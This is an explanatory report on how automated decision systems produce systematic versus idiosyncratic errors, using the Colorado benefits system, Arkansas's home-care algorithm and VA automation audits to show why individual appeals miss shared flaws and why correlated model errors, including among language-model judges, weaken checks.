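# Systematic and idiosyncratic errors in automated decisions, and what case-by-case review misses

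## Two kinds of error and two ways of checking decisions

Governments and companies use software to decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a family gets a benefit, a taxpayer owes money, or a traveller may board a plane. The program either issues the decision itself or makes a recommendation that an official approves. Both arrangements produce two kinds of error.

An *idiosyncratic error* is a wrong decision whose cause is particular to that case, so it reveals little about other cases. For example, a clerk reads £190 on a payslip as £1,900, and the software, working correctly on a wrong number, refuses the claim. A *systematic error* is a wrong decision caused by a flaw in the rule, data, software or procedure, and it recurs in every case that meets the same conditions. Suppose the law lets applicants subtract childcare costs from their income, but a programmer leaves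 out the subtraction for the self-employed. Until somebody corrects the program, it refuses every self-employed parent whose childcare costs would have brought them under the income limit. Those parents are the flaw's *affected group*, meaning all the people whose cases meet the conditions under which it produces a wrong decision. Their refusals are *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because they share a cause.

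### One refusal, several possible causes

The two kinds of error can look identical from the outside. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, gives an example based on the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who could get food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A woman of sixty tells a caseworker that she has lost her apartment, stayed two weeks with her sister and now lives on the street. Federal law counts even people staying temporarily in somebody else's home as homeless, for up to ninety days, and homeless people can qualify for a larger food stamp allotment. The caseworker enters the facts, but the system does not class the woman as homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result.

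The caseworker may have misunderstood the story about the sister, which would be an idiosyncratic error. Or a programmer may have coded a rule that shut out anyone who had stayed with relatives, a systematic error that would have given every applicant in Colorado with a similar story the same answer. The refusal could also involve both kinds of error. The system asked caseworkers to enter whether an applicant was a "beggar", which neither federal nor state policy required. The caseworker's answer would be a judgement about one woman, but the question was part of the program and came up in other people's cases too.

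The woman has no way to find out which it was. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which Citron cites, found that the system displayed "Eligibility Denied" whether an applicant failed on income, family relationship or living arrangements.

Judges can be in much the same position as the applicant. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police had arrested a man on a warrant that had been recalled months earlier, because nobody had updated the local database. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly on the ground that the mistake was not systematic. *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, raises the question of how the justices could be sure. A single out-of-date entry could result from a one-off lapse or a badly run database, and someone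 who saw only that entry could not tell which.

A systematic error need not be malicious or go against the applicant. Colorado's system also made systematic errors in applicants' favor, giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. People make systematic errors too. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report on how US agencies check their own decisions, point out that experienced officials develop mental shortcuts, which can put their decisions out of line with current policy. An official with a bad shortcut will repeat the mistake across a whole caseload, but a miscoded rule affects every official's cases.

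### Checking one decision and checking many

*Case-by-case review* is any check of whether a single decision is right. It includes human sign-off, internal reconsideration, complaints and appeals. This report treats sign-off and appeal as the same kind of check because in both, somebody opens one file and judges whether the result is correct. People often see them as very different safeguards because sign-off comes before a decision takes effect and an appeal comes after.

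Both arrangements were common in the American systems that Citron surveyed. A federal service that matched databases to find parents who owed child support let people appeal after it had wrongly identified them. In Colorado, Texas and California, caseworkers reviewed and finalised the benefit systems' recommendations, but the systems still produced vast numbers of wrong decisions. Citron concluded that the practical difference between a fully automated system and one with a human in it "should not be overstated", and she put much of the blame on caseworkers' trust in computers. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a caseworker without that trust who caught the error in the homeless woman's file and overrode it would have corrected only that file. If there was a rule that excluded people who had stayed with relatives, it would still have applied in every other office.

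*Aggregate monitoring* is any check that examines many decisions together for patterns, rates or changes. The simplest form is pooling complaints to see whether they are similar. A *random audit* is a full re-examination of decisions chosen by chance, whether or not anyone complained. A *control chart* plots a rate over time, such as the share of claims refused each week, with limits that mark when a change exceeds ordinary variation. All of these can produce a *false alarm*, which signals a systematic error where there is none. For example, ten similar complaints from one town may result from a broken rule, or from a local advice centre that helps more people complain.

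An audit also needs to compare the system's decisions with a *reference decision*, which is the answer that a trusted, independent re-examination gives for the case. To be independent, the re-examination has to start from the law and the evidence, because an auditor who puts the same facts back through the same software will get any wrong answer again and mark it correct.

Agreeing on what "correct" means is also difficult. Ho and colleagues report that the US Social Security Administration asks whether a decision is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy, while the Board of Veterans' Appeals has used the simpler standard of "deficiency free". They also warn that a very strict standard may replace the original official's judgement with the reviewer's in cases where reasonable people would differ. Colorado figures collected by Citron show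 how much the definition matters. The state's official food stamp error rate was 7.42% in 2005, up from about 2.93% before the new system and compared with a national rate of 5.48%. Yet when the state auditor sampled food stamp applications, 72% had at least one error. Both figures can be right, presumably because a file can contain a mistake that leaves the benefit unchanged.

### The model agency

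A hypothetical agency, the *model agency*, makes 100,000 decisions a year. Of these, 3,000 contain idiosyncratic errors, scattered across the caseload, each with its own small cause. The software also has one flaw, which makes every decision wrong for a group of 1,000 people. For simplicity, the scattered errors all fall outside that group, and "error" means only that the decision itself is wrong.

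| | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Share wrong | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 3,000 | 3.03% | 3,000 |
| Whole agency | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% | 3,001 |

The agency gets 96% of its decisions right, but a quarter of its errors (1,000 out of 4,000) have a single cause. An official who reverses one of the scattered errors has fixed that problem, while reversing one decision from the affected group leaves 999 other people with the wrong answer, and next year's applicants who meet the same conditions will get it too. Repairing the flaw prevents about 1,000 errors a year, and the agency would have to stop 1,000 unrelated slips to prevent as many of the scattered ones.

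The overall error rate doesn't reveal the flaw, because an agency with 4,000 scattered errors and no flaw would also be wrong 4% of the time. Aggregate monitoring therefore has to establish whether errors cluster, and around what, as well as count them. Anyone who learns *why* one decision in the affected group is wrong knows that the other 999 are wrong too, whereas learning that one decision outside the group is wrong leaves the chance that another is wrong at about 3%. A check that closes the file once the individual has a remedy makes no use of this valuable knowledge about the rest of the group.

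In a real agency, unlike the model one, a flaw may produce a wrong result in only some of the cases it touches, and there is usually more than one flaw. Between September 2004 and April 2007, by Citron's account, programmers embedded more than nine hundred incorrect rules in the Colorado system. One refused Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets were above limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law. Each wrong rule affected its own group, and some people may well have belonged to several. Citron thought the state found these rules largely because the failure was so spectacular, and that they might have stayed hidden if it had been milder, as it is in the model agency.

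### From benefit hearings to program code

The idea of looking across cases is older than the software. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare benefits. The hope was that hearings would make decisions more accurate, but the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw doubted that they would be enough. He wrote of a "management side" of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that to get decisions right, agencies had to manage for accuracy as well as hear individual objections.

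Mashaw's work informed the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Mashaw (1973), in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, reviewed several programmes in some detail, including social security disability benefits, veterans' pensions, compensation for harbour workers and federally funded public assistance. In the recommendation that followed that June, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), ACUS called on agencies to develop measures of accuracy, timeliness and fairness, apply them continuously, and use the results to identify what needed improving. It asked for "statistical quality assurance reporting systems" that could separate types of case and stages of the process, and trace problems to a particular office or, where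 appropriate, a particular official. Part of the reasoning was that claimants often lacked the money or technical help to appeal, so an agency that waited for appeals would not hear from many of the people it had wronged.

Mashaw favoured sampling for more than its economy. According to Ho and colleagues, he called appeals "mysteriously selective" and argued that a proper sample reveals patterns, which helps an agency tell random errors from systematic ones. He also thought that an agency that corrects all its errors one at a time is under less pressure to find out what causes them. The people in those files would surely prefer the correction, but he identified a real weakness of case-by-case review that more reviewers would not fix. Later experience at the Social Security Administration fits his argument. By the early 2000s, the agency had learned that the reasons for sending decisions back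 to judges stayed largely the same over time, and that sending them back had not changed the judges' behaviour much.

Almost fifty years later, ACUS returned to the subject in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), which distinguishes problems in individual cases from systemic ones. It treats quality assurance as separate from appeals because its main purpose is not to correct individual decisions. It also cautions agencies against judging their quality by appealed cases alone, which may not be representative. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, Ho, Marcus and Ray explain that quality assurance is needed because appeals correct errors one case at a time, so many errors will escape them when an agency errs on a large scale.

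Mashaw was writing about officials who applied rules. Citron showed what changes when programmers put the rules into code. American law had long separated deciding individual cases from making general rules. When an agency decides a case on the facts of one person's situation, that person is entitled to be heard. When it makes a rule for large numbers of people, individual hearings are impractical, so the public gets a chance to comment on the rule instead. Citron argued that an automated system does both at once. The Colorado programmers who mistranslated policy into code had in effect made new rules for the whole state without public comment. The system then applied those rules to one person at a time, in decisions that looked like ordinary individual rulings. Her best evidence comes from programs like this, whose rules people write by hand, though she made related criticisms of systems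 that match records or search for patterns in data.

Citron also saw that the usual test for how much procedure a person deserves works badly here. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh what the person stands to lose and how much an extra safeguard would improve accuracy against what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert examination of the model agency's code costs $100,000 and each wrong decision costs the applicant $1,000. At one applicant's hearing, the examination costs a hundred times what is at stake, and a court would reasonably refuse it. Across all 1,000 affected applicants, the stake is $1 million, ten times the cost of the examination. Whether the examination seems worthwhile therefore depends on how many cases the court considers. Citron's proposed remedy included a form of active quality control by the agency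 itself, which is close to what Mashaw had proposed before benefit systems worked this way.

Larger government examples have since included Australia's Robodebt scheme, which kept raising unlawful welfare debts while people were winning their appeals, and the United Kingdom's suspension of Child Benefit payments in 2025 based on faulty travel records. In the model agency, the same flaw has caused wrong decisions for 1,000 people, and each person knows only about their own. How could anyone discover that these errors share a cause, how quickly and with how many false alarms could they do it, and whose job is it to look?

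## How one flaw produces thousands of linked errors

A benefit decision begins with a law and ends with a letter to the applicant. In between, programmers turn the law into code, officials supply data about the applicant, and staff follow a set procedure. Some agencies also use a model that makes predictions from past cases. A flaw shared by many decisions can enter at any of these points.

### Where shared flaws enter

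One flaw most directly produces many linked errors when a programmer gets a rule wrong, which happened about nine hundred times in Colorado. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), a study of American lawsuits over automated decisions, mentions one of those rules, which denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions in violation of Colorado law. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a different kind of wrong rule, which averaged people's income over periods when their earnings varied.

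Sometimes the code contains the correct general rule but lacks an exception, like the childcare deduction for the self-employed in the earlier example. Similarly, a New Zealand system lacked an exemption for the Winter Energy Payment. Missing exceptions are probably harder to notice than wrong general rules, because most decisions are still correct and testers may never try the unusual case.

In Idaho, the fault lay largely in the data. In 2011 the state adopted a budget tool for disabled people who receive care at home under Medicaid. An assessor scored each person's needs on a form and typed the scores into the tool, which used a database to calculate a budget. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that a judge found the state had developed the tool from a small, unrepresentative set of data.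 Officials knew they had to recalibrate it every year to keep up with the cost of care, but they didn't. The judge also saw a "high likelihood of human error" in the way assessors recorded and transferred so much information. Those errors would be idiosyncratic, but the out-of-date costs affected everybody's budget. The lawsuit became a class action on behalf of more than 4,000 people. Gaps in travel records did similar damage in the United Kingdom's Child Benefit suspensions.

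Other systems work for most people and fail on one kind of case. Calo and Citron report that the matching behind the US No-Fly List was too crude to tell similar names apart and wrongly flagged thousands of people, including military veterans and toddlers. Statistical models can fail in a less obvious way. Brown and colleagues describe tools that estimate a person's needs from the average needs of people with the same diagnosis. Such a tool could be right on average and still underestimate the needs of everyone whose condition is unusually severe.

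An agency can also create a systematic error by changing its procedure, even if the law, the applicants and their circumstances stay the same. Arkansas changed its procedure for home care in 2016, and the new procedure had two coding faults.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid program ARChoices pays for home care for elderly and disabled adults who might otherwise need a nursing home. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people in the program, a nurse used to visit each person, ask roughly 30 questions and decide how many hours of care they should get each week. From 2013 the nurse used a computerised questionnaire with more than 280 questions but still set the hours. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set them instead.

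The algorithm was called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. Its designer was Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, president of InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers that licenses such tools to many states. RUGs used about 60 items from the questionnaire, including diagnoses such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, treatments such as dialysis, and symptoms such as fever. Nurses also scored how much help a person needed to eat, use the toilet or move in bed, from 0 for independent to 6 for total dependence. A long series of branching tests then sorted the person into one of 23 groups. The state had chosen a fixed number of weekly hours for each group, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

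Because the tests branched, a small difference in answers could put someone in a much less generous group. A single point, such as one for a fever in the past three days, could greatly change a person's hours for the whole year, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021).

When the state reviewed the program in May 2016, it found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. That figure isn't an error rate, because some of those people may have received exactly what the new rules prescribed. State officials also said that many others had gained hours and that the nurses' discretion had made favouritism possible. Fries told The Guardian that his tool divides the available money as fairly as possible and isn't designed to calculate how much care a person needs. On that view, a group has too few hours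 because the budget is small, and the algorithm may have sorted everyone correctly.

Two of the problems, however, were in the software. The vendor that turned Fries's code into a working program had used a version that omitted diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, so the program miscalculated care for hundreds of people, usually allotting too little. The vendor accepted blame for the cerebral palsy error. The diabetes omission is more debatable, because New York used the same version and Fries called the choice between versions marginal. He nonetheless estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of participants, or roughly 1,500 people in a program of about 8,000. The Markup (2020) reported that without a lawsuit, the people affected had little chance of challenging the result.

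The lawsuit began when Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, got calls from one person after another whose hours had fallen although their health had not improved. The agency couldn't tell him why. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. De Liban worked out the reason by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. His comparison was a form of aggregate monitoring, but he did it from outside the agency and it covered only the people who happened to call.

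The case went to trial in October 2016. The plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), her care had fallen from 46 hours a week to 35 under the new system. When Fries testified, De Liban asked him to work out by hand which group she belonged in, and his answer differed from the software's. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that there had been a mistake and that the state would restore her hours.

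Fries had in effect produced a reference decision, but a narrow one, because he compared the software with the algorithm it was supposed to carry out. This could expose a missing diagnosis, but not whether the algorithm itself was sound. For example, the algorithm allotted a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone, a result De Liban listed among the "algorithmic absurdities". Fries conceded that there were probably other mistakes, but Calo and Citron note that he offered no systematic way to find them.

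Some of the absurd results may not have been the algorithm's fault. Calo and Citron blame the system for cutting the care of a man recorded as having no foot problems because he was an amputee. The Guardian attributes a similar case to the assessor's mistake. In that case, a double amputee appeared to have no trouble getting around because he used a wheelchair. As with the homeless woman in Colorado, a reviewer cannot tell from one man's file whether a single assessor misread the question or the handbook led assessors to read it that way.

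Jacobs won her case, but on a narrow ground. The judge found that the state had not given her proper notice of the reasons for the cut, but he rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016, published by Justia). His order applied only to her, although the state promised to improve its notices for everybody. In January 2017 seven other participants sued in a state court, arguing that the state had not told the public enough about the algorithm before adopting it. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court first stopped the department from reducing those seven people's hours. In May 2018, after the algorithm had been in use for 28 months, the court barred the department from using it for anyone until the department had adopted the rule properly.

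Individual appeals had achieved even less. De Liban said that at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. In emails about the cerebral palsy fault, state officials first suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, even though the officials themselves had not known about the fault. One of them eventually concluded that the right thing was to compensate everyone affected.

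Arkansas Online reported that a federal Medicaid official had told the state not to go back to letting nurses use their discretion in allocating hours. The state's next system also used algorithms. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the campaigners who had opposed the old system, the new one found 30% of participants ineligible for any care.

### Averaging removes scatter but not bias

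The federal official had a point, because nurses make mistakes too. Suppose a certain woman needs 40 hours of care a week. The nurses who assess her give her 2 hours too few on average, because they all learned from the same cautious guidelines. Their assessments also vary around that average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6 hours. The shared 2-hour shortfall is called the *bias*. The scatter has a *variance* of 36, which is the standard deviation squared.

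A common way to measure total error is to square each nurse's error and take the average, which gives the *mean squared error*. Write one nurse's error as b + e, where b is the shared bias and e is her own deviation. Its square is b² + 2be + e². Across many nurses the deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of e² is the variance. This leaves:

**mean squared error = bias² + variance**

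For one nurse, the mean squared error is 4 + 36 = 40. If ten nurses assess the woman independently and the agency averages their answers, high and low deviations partly cancel, and the variance falls to 36/10 = 3.6. The bias doesn't fall, because all ten nurses share it, so the mean squared error is 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. With a hundred nurses it is 4.36, and no number of nurses can bring it below 4.

Now suppose a program always gives her 3 hours too few. It has no scatter, so its mean squared error is 3² = 9, which makes it much more accurate than a single nurse and slightly less accurate than the average of ten. An agency that automates can therefore reduce its typical error while making all the remaining error systematic. The woman loses 3 hours every year, and so does everyone with the same answers on the questionnaire. Under the nurses, she might have had a generous assessment the next time.

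Real systems usually produce both systematic and idiosyncratic errors. Arkansas still relied on nurses to fill in the questionnaire, and De Liban said the same people in the same condition sometimes got wildly different scores, though Fries said studies suggest this is rare. The algorithm removed the variation in how nurses converted needs into hours of care, but not any variation in how they recorded those needs.

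### How correlation changes the error count

Correlation also makes the total number of errors much less predictable. Each decision counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the chance of an error is p, the variance of one decision is p(1−p), and the variances of n independent decisions add up to np(1−p).

When errors are correlated, each pair of decisions adds something more. If the correlation between two decisions is r, their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is r × p(1−p). There are n(n−1) such terms, because each of the n decisions pairs with n−1 others. The total is:

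**variance of the error count = np(1−p) + n(n−1)rp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]**

The model agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 4%, so it can expect 4,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the variance of that count would be np(1−p) = 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 3,840, and the standard deviation would be the square root of 3,840, or about 62. The count would then rarely differ from 4,000 by more than about 120.

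Suppose r is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration and not measured at any agency. Learning that one decision is wrong would then raise the estimated chance that another is wrong only from 4% to just under 5%. But the term in square brackets becomes 1 + 99,999 × 0.01, or about 1,001, so the variance is about a thousand times larger and the standard deviation rises from 62 to about 1,960. The expected number of errors is still 4,000, but a year with 2,000 or 6,000 would not be unusual.

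Ordinary software updates can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose the agency installs new software every January, and half the versions get 2% of decisions wrong while the other half get 6% wrong. The average error rate is 4%, and the correlation is about 0.0104. In any one year the agency will have about 2,000 errors or about 6,000, depending on the version, and almost never 4,000.

Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information, which here is 100,000/1,001, or about 100. This year's 100,000 decisions all came from one version of the software, so an agency studying the software's performance over the years would learn about as much from them as from 100 decisions with unrelated errors. The agency could still count this year's errors exactly by re-examining every case, but that count would be a poor guide to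 the next version.

The formula also applies to officials, whose mental shortcuts link the errors within their own caseloads. Suppose 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each, and any two decisions by the same official have a correlation of 0.01, while decisions by different officials are uncorrelated. The (n−1) in square brackets becomes 999, because each decision is correlated only with the other 999 in the same caseload.

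| Who decides the 100,000 cases | Linked decisions | Standard deviation of the error count | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's errors are linked | None | 62 | 100,000 |
| 100 officials, each with their own habits | Within each caseload of 1,000 | 205 | 9,100 |
| One program | All 100,000 | 1,960 | 100 |

Because the officials have different habits, their errors partly cancel out across the agency, so their standard deviation is about a tenth of the program's. If they had all trained from the same flawed manual, their errors would be linked across the whole agency, and the last row of the table would apply to them too.

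### When organisations share a model

The same reasoning applies to several organisations that use similar software. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject the same good applicant in one case out of a thousand. If they license the same model and feed it the same data, all three will reject one good applicant in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both situations, so none could see the difference in its own records.

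In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this situation, which they called *algorithmic monoculture*. In their mathematical model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. Yet under certain conditions, the people they hire can be worse on average when both adopt it. The firm that chooses second has to take the next name from the same flawed ranking, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the applicants independently.

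Other researchers have tested whether models that share training data or a pre-trained model all fail the same people. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared how often every model got the same person wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Sharing training data reliably made these common failures more frequent relative to that baseline. Results for models built on the same large pre-trained model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets, and found some people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly.

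Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, raise the same question on a larger scale, because a handful of companies supply so many organisations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 of them. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models that choose among them at random will agree a third of the time. The correlation was higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so an organisation that buys a better model from a different company may still get many of the same errors.

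Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because models that have nothing else in common will tend to choose the same plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues introduced a different measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to each option. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it.

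### Using one model to check another

These findings matter for any agency that plans to have a second model check the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language models acting as judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. The formula for equivalent independent decisions also applies to judges, and it makes these ten equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. When the researchers accounted for shared errors, up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems no longer showed one to be significantly better.

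Suppose the agency buys a second model, which also gets 4% of cases wrong, and sends every disagreement to an official. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same case only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, so the second model would miss 160 of the agency's 4,000 errors. With a correlation of 0.21, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04² + 0.21 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.97%, and the second model would miss about 970. It would still be valuable, because it would catch three-quarters of the errors, but officials who assumed independence would underestimate the undetected errors by a factor of six. The 0.21 correlation comes from judging tasks rather than benefit claims, so an agency would have to measure its own.

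Switching to a different type of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" at grading work against a set of criteria. The automated judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The researchers could not separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters. Where the raters disagreed, some supposed errors may have been reasonable answers.

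An average correlation also does not show which errors the models share. Hossain and colleagues found that errors common to most judges affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a few, and they recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors before relying on a consensus. In the example agency, the second model might catch nearly all of the 3,000 scattered errors. But if its developers had trained it on the agency's past decisions, it would also have learned to refuse the 1,000 people in the affected group. Both models would then refuse all of them, and no official would see those refusals.

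## Why wrong decisions look isolated to the reviewer

If neither the software nor an official flags a refusal, only the person refused is left to object. That person has to suspect an error, appeal, and persist until somebody reviews the file. Some people drop out at every step, so reviewers see only a small share of the errors, one at a time.

### From error to appeal

People often can't tell that something has gone wrong, because they see only their own case. In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used software to allocate school places and did not tell parents. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son received one of those places, describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies. She points out that each family knew its own address, the schools it had asked for and the school it got, which was a tiny part of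 the data. Parents noticed anyway because some results were bizarre, such as children not getting a place at a school they could see from their kitchen window. A benefit that is 5% too low is not obviously wrong in this way.

Someone who notices a wrong decision may assume that the rules are harsh or that they filled in the form badly. Even if they suspect an error, appealing takes time, confidence and sometimes money. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay about appeals against automated decisions, gives the example of families unhappy with a predicted exam grade. Some families will be better equipped to appeal than others, so the errors that reach a reviewer are unlikely to be a representative sample.

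In the Arkansas home-care program, roughly 4,000 people lost hours of care, and at one point 196 of them, just under 5%, had appealed. This is only a rough guide to how few people appeal wrong decisions, because some of the cuts may have been correct and more people may have appealed later. Only nine of the 196 had won, but that is weak evidence of the software's accuracy because its code had faults.

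A low appeal rate doesn't require any single step to be very hard. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the 1,000 people in the model agency's affected group notice a problem. Of those 500, 40% suspect that the agency made a mistake, half of that 200 appeal, and half of that 100 persist:

**1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50**

If the agency wrote such clear letters that everybody noticed the problem, 100 people would reach a reviewer, and 900 still would not.

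### Errors in the claimant's favour

Almost nobody appeals an error that gives them money they should not have, because they have no reason to complain and usually don't know about the mistake.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a system in which most errors would be of this kind. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. Since May 2020 it has been phasing in software that reads the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules and, if the claim meets them, grants the benefit and writes the letter without human involvement. Claims the software can't grant go to staff, so it never refuses one. The survivors whose claims it decides therefore get the benefit they applied for, though not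 always the right amount.

The auditors estimated that the software had granted about 8,100 claims from September 2023 to August 2024, and they re-examined 160. Press accounts reported errors in 8,000 of the claims (for example, North Carolina radio station WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, 2026). But in most cases the evidence supported the grant, and the defects were in the paperwork.

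| Problem | Files in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |

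Only the first row counts wrong outcomes. Nine files is a small number, so the auditors reported a cautious minimum of 190 wrong payments, about 2% of the grants. Their best estimate was 418, about 5%, with a plausible range from 124 to 713. They estimated improper payments at $6.7 million, with a minimum of $2.7 million. The $2.7 million includes underpayments, although WHQR described it as overpayments. For example, the software sometimes left out an extra sum for surviving spouses who needed a caregiver.

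A lawyer told WHQR about one of the wrong grants. The veteran had service-connected hypertension, or high blood pressure, and the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, as the cause of death. The software treated the death as service-connected. If it did so because the names were similar, it would do the same for every veteran with that combination, and survivors would be unlikely to appeal.

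Every file in the investigators' sample was a grant, so they could hardly have found any wrongful denials. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that they had found none.

The paperwork for all 160 decisions failed the same requirement on evidence. That uniformity suggests a systematic error, such as a template with something missing. Staff rarely make errors so consistently. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 34% of 27,100 cases about reducing veterans' disability payments. The two rates can't show whether people or software do better work, because they concern different decisions and requirements.

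Survivors who had just received a benefit had little reason to complain about an incomplete list of evidence, but the omitted findings could matter later. Once the VA has formally found that a death was service-connected, for instance, later decision-makers must normally accept that finding. If the VA tries to stop the payments, a survivor whose letter never mentioned the finding may not know to rely on it.

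The VA had earlier chances to catch these problems. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report that month because they thought the decision and letter together listed enough evidence. The VA also ran quality reviews, but the checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right outcome. It left out most of what the law and the VA's manual required the decisions and letters to include.

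The Veterans Benefits Administration, which runs the system, maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, although its own staff had agreed with the auditors' findings about evidence and missing notices. It also defended having a separate checklist, arguing that checklists for staff are meant to catch human variation, which software doesn't have. Software does lack that variation, but it can still be biased, and a paragraph missing from every letter is still a defect.

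Some of the other defects counted as defects only under the standard in force at the time. The VA's manual required a long explanation for each decision until March 2025, when the auditors shared their findings and the VA dropped the requirement. Judged by the new manual, at least 7,900 decisions from the audit period would have had one defect fewer.

The auditors saw similar errors in 20 decisions from September and October 2025. In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to improve the checklist, but its recommendation to fix the automation remained open.

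Errors against survivors can also go uncorrected. In a separate review of automated burial claims, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that 83% contained an error and that about 2,000 of them, or 16%, had led to underpayments. The underpayments totaled about $1.9 million, or roughly $950 per claim. The underpaid survivors had a reason to appeal, but a bereaved family may not know what the VA should have paid for transporting a body, and may not want to dispute $950.

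### Fifty appeals among five hundred

Suppose 5% of the people whom the model agency wrongs complete an appeal. That is 50 people from the affected group and 150 of the 3,000 with scattered errors. Another 300 people appeal correct decisions. The agency divides the 500 appeals equally among 25 reviewers.

| Type of decision | Appeals | Average per reviewer | Still wrong if every justified appeal succeeds |
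|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of the flaw | 50 | 2 | 950 |
| Wrong for a scattered reason | 150 | 6 | 2,850 |
| Correct | 300 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 3,800 |

Even if the reviewers do their job perfectly, 950 people in the affected group still have the wrong decision.

The reviewers also reverse 40% of the decisions they see, although only 4% of the agency's decisions are wrong. The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals, so by itself it is not evidence that the agency is failing or that the appeals process works. If another 500 people appealed against correct decisions, the rate would fall to 20% with no change in the software.

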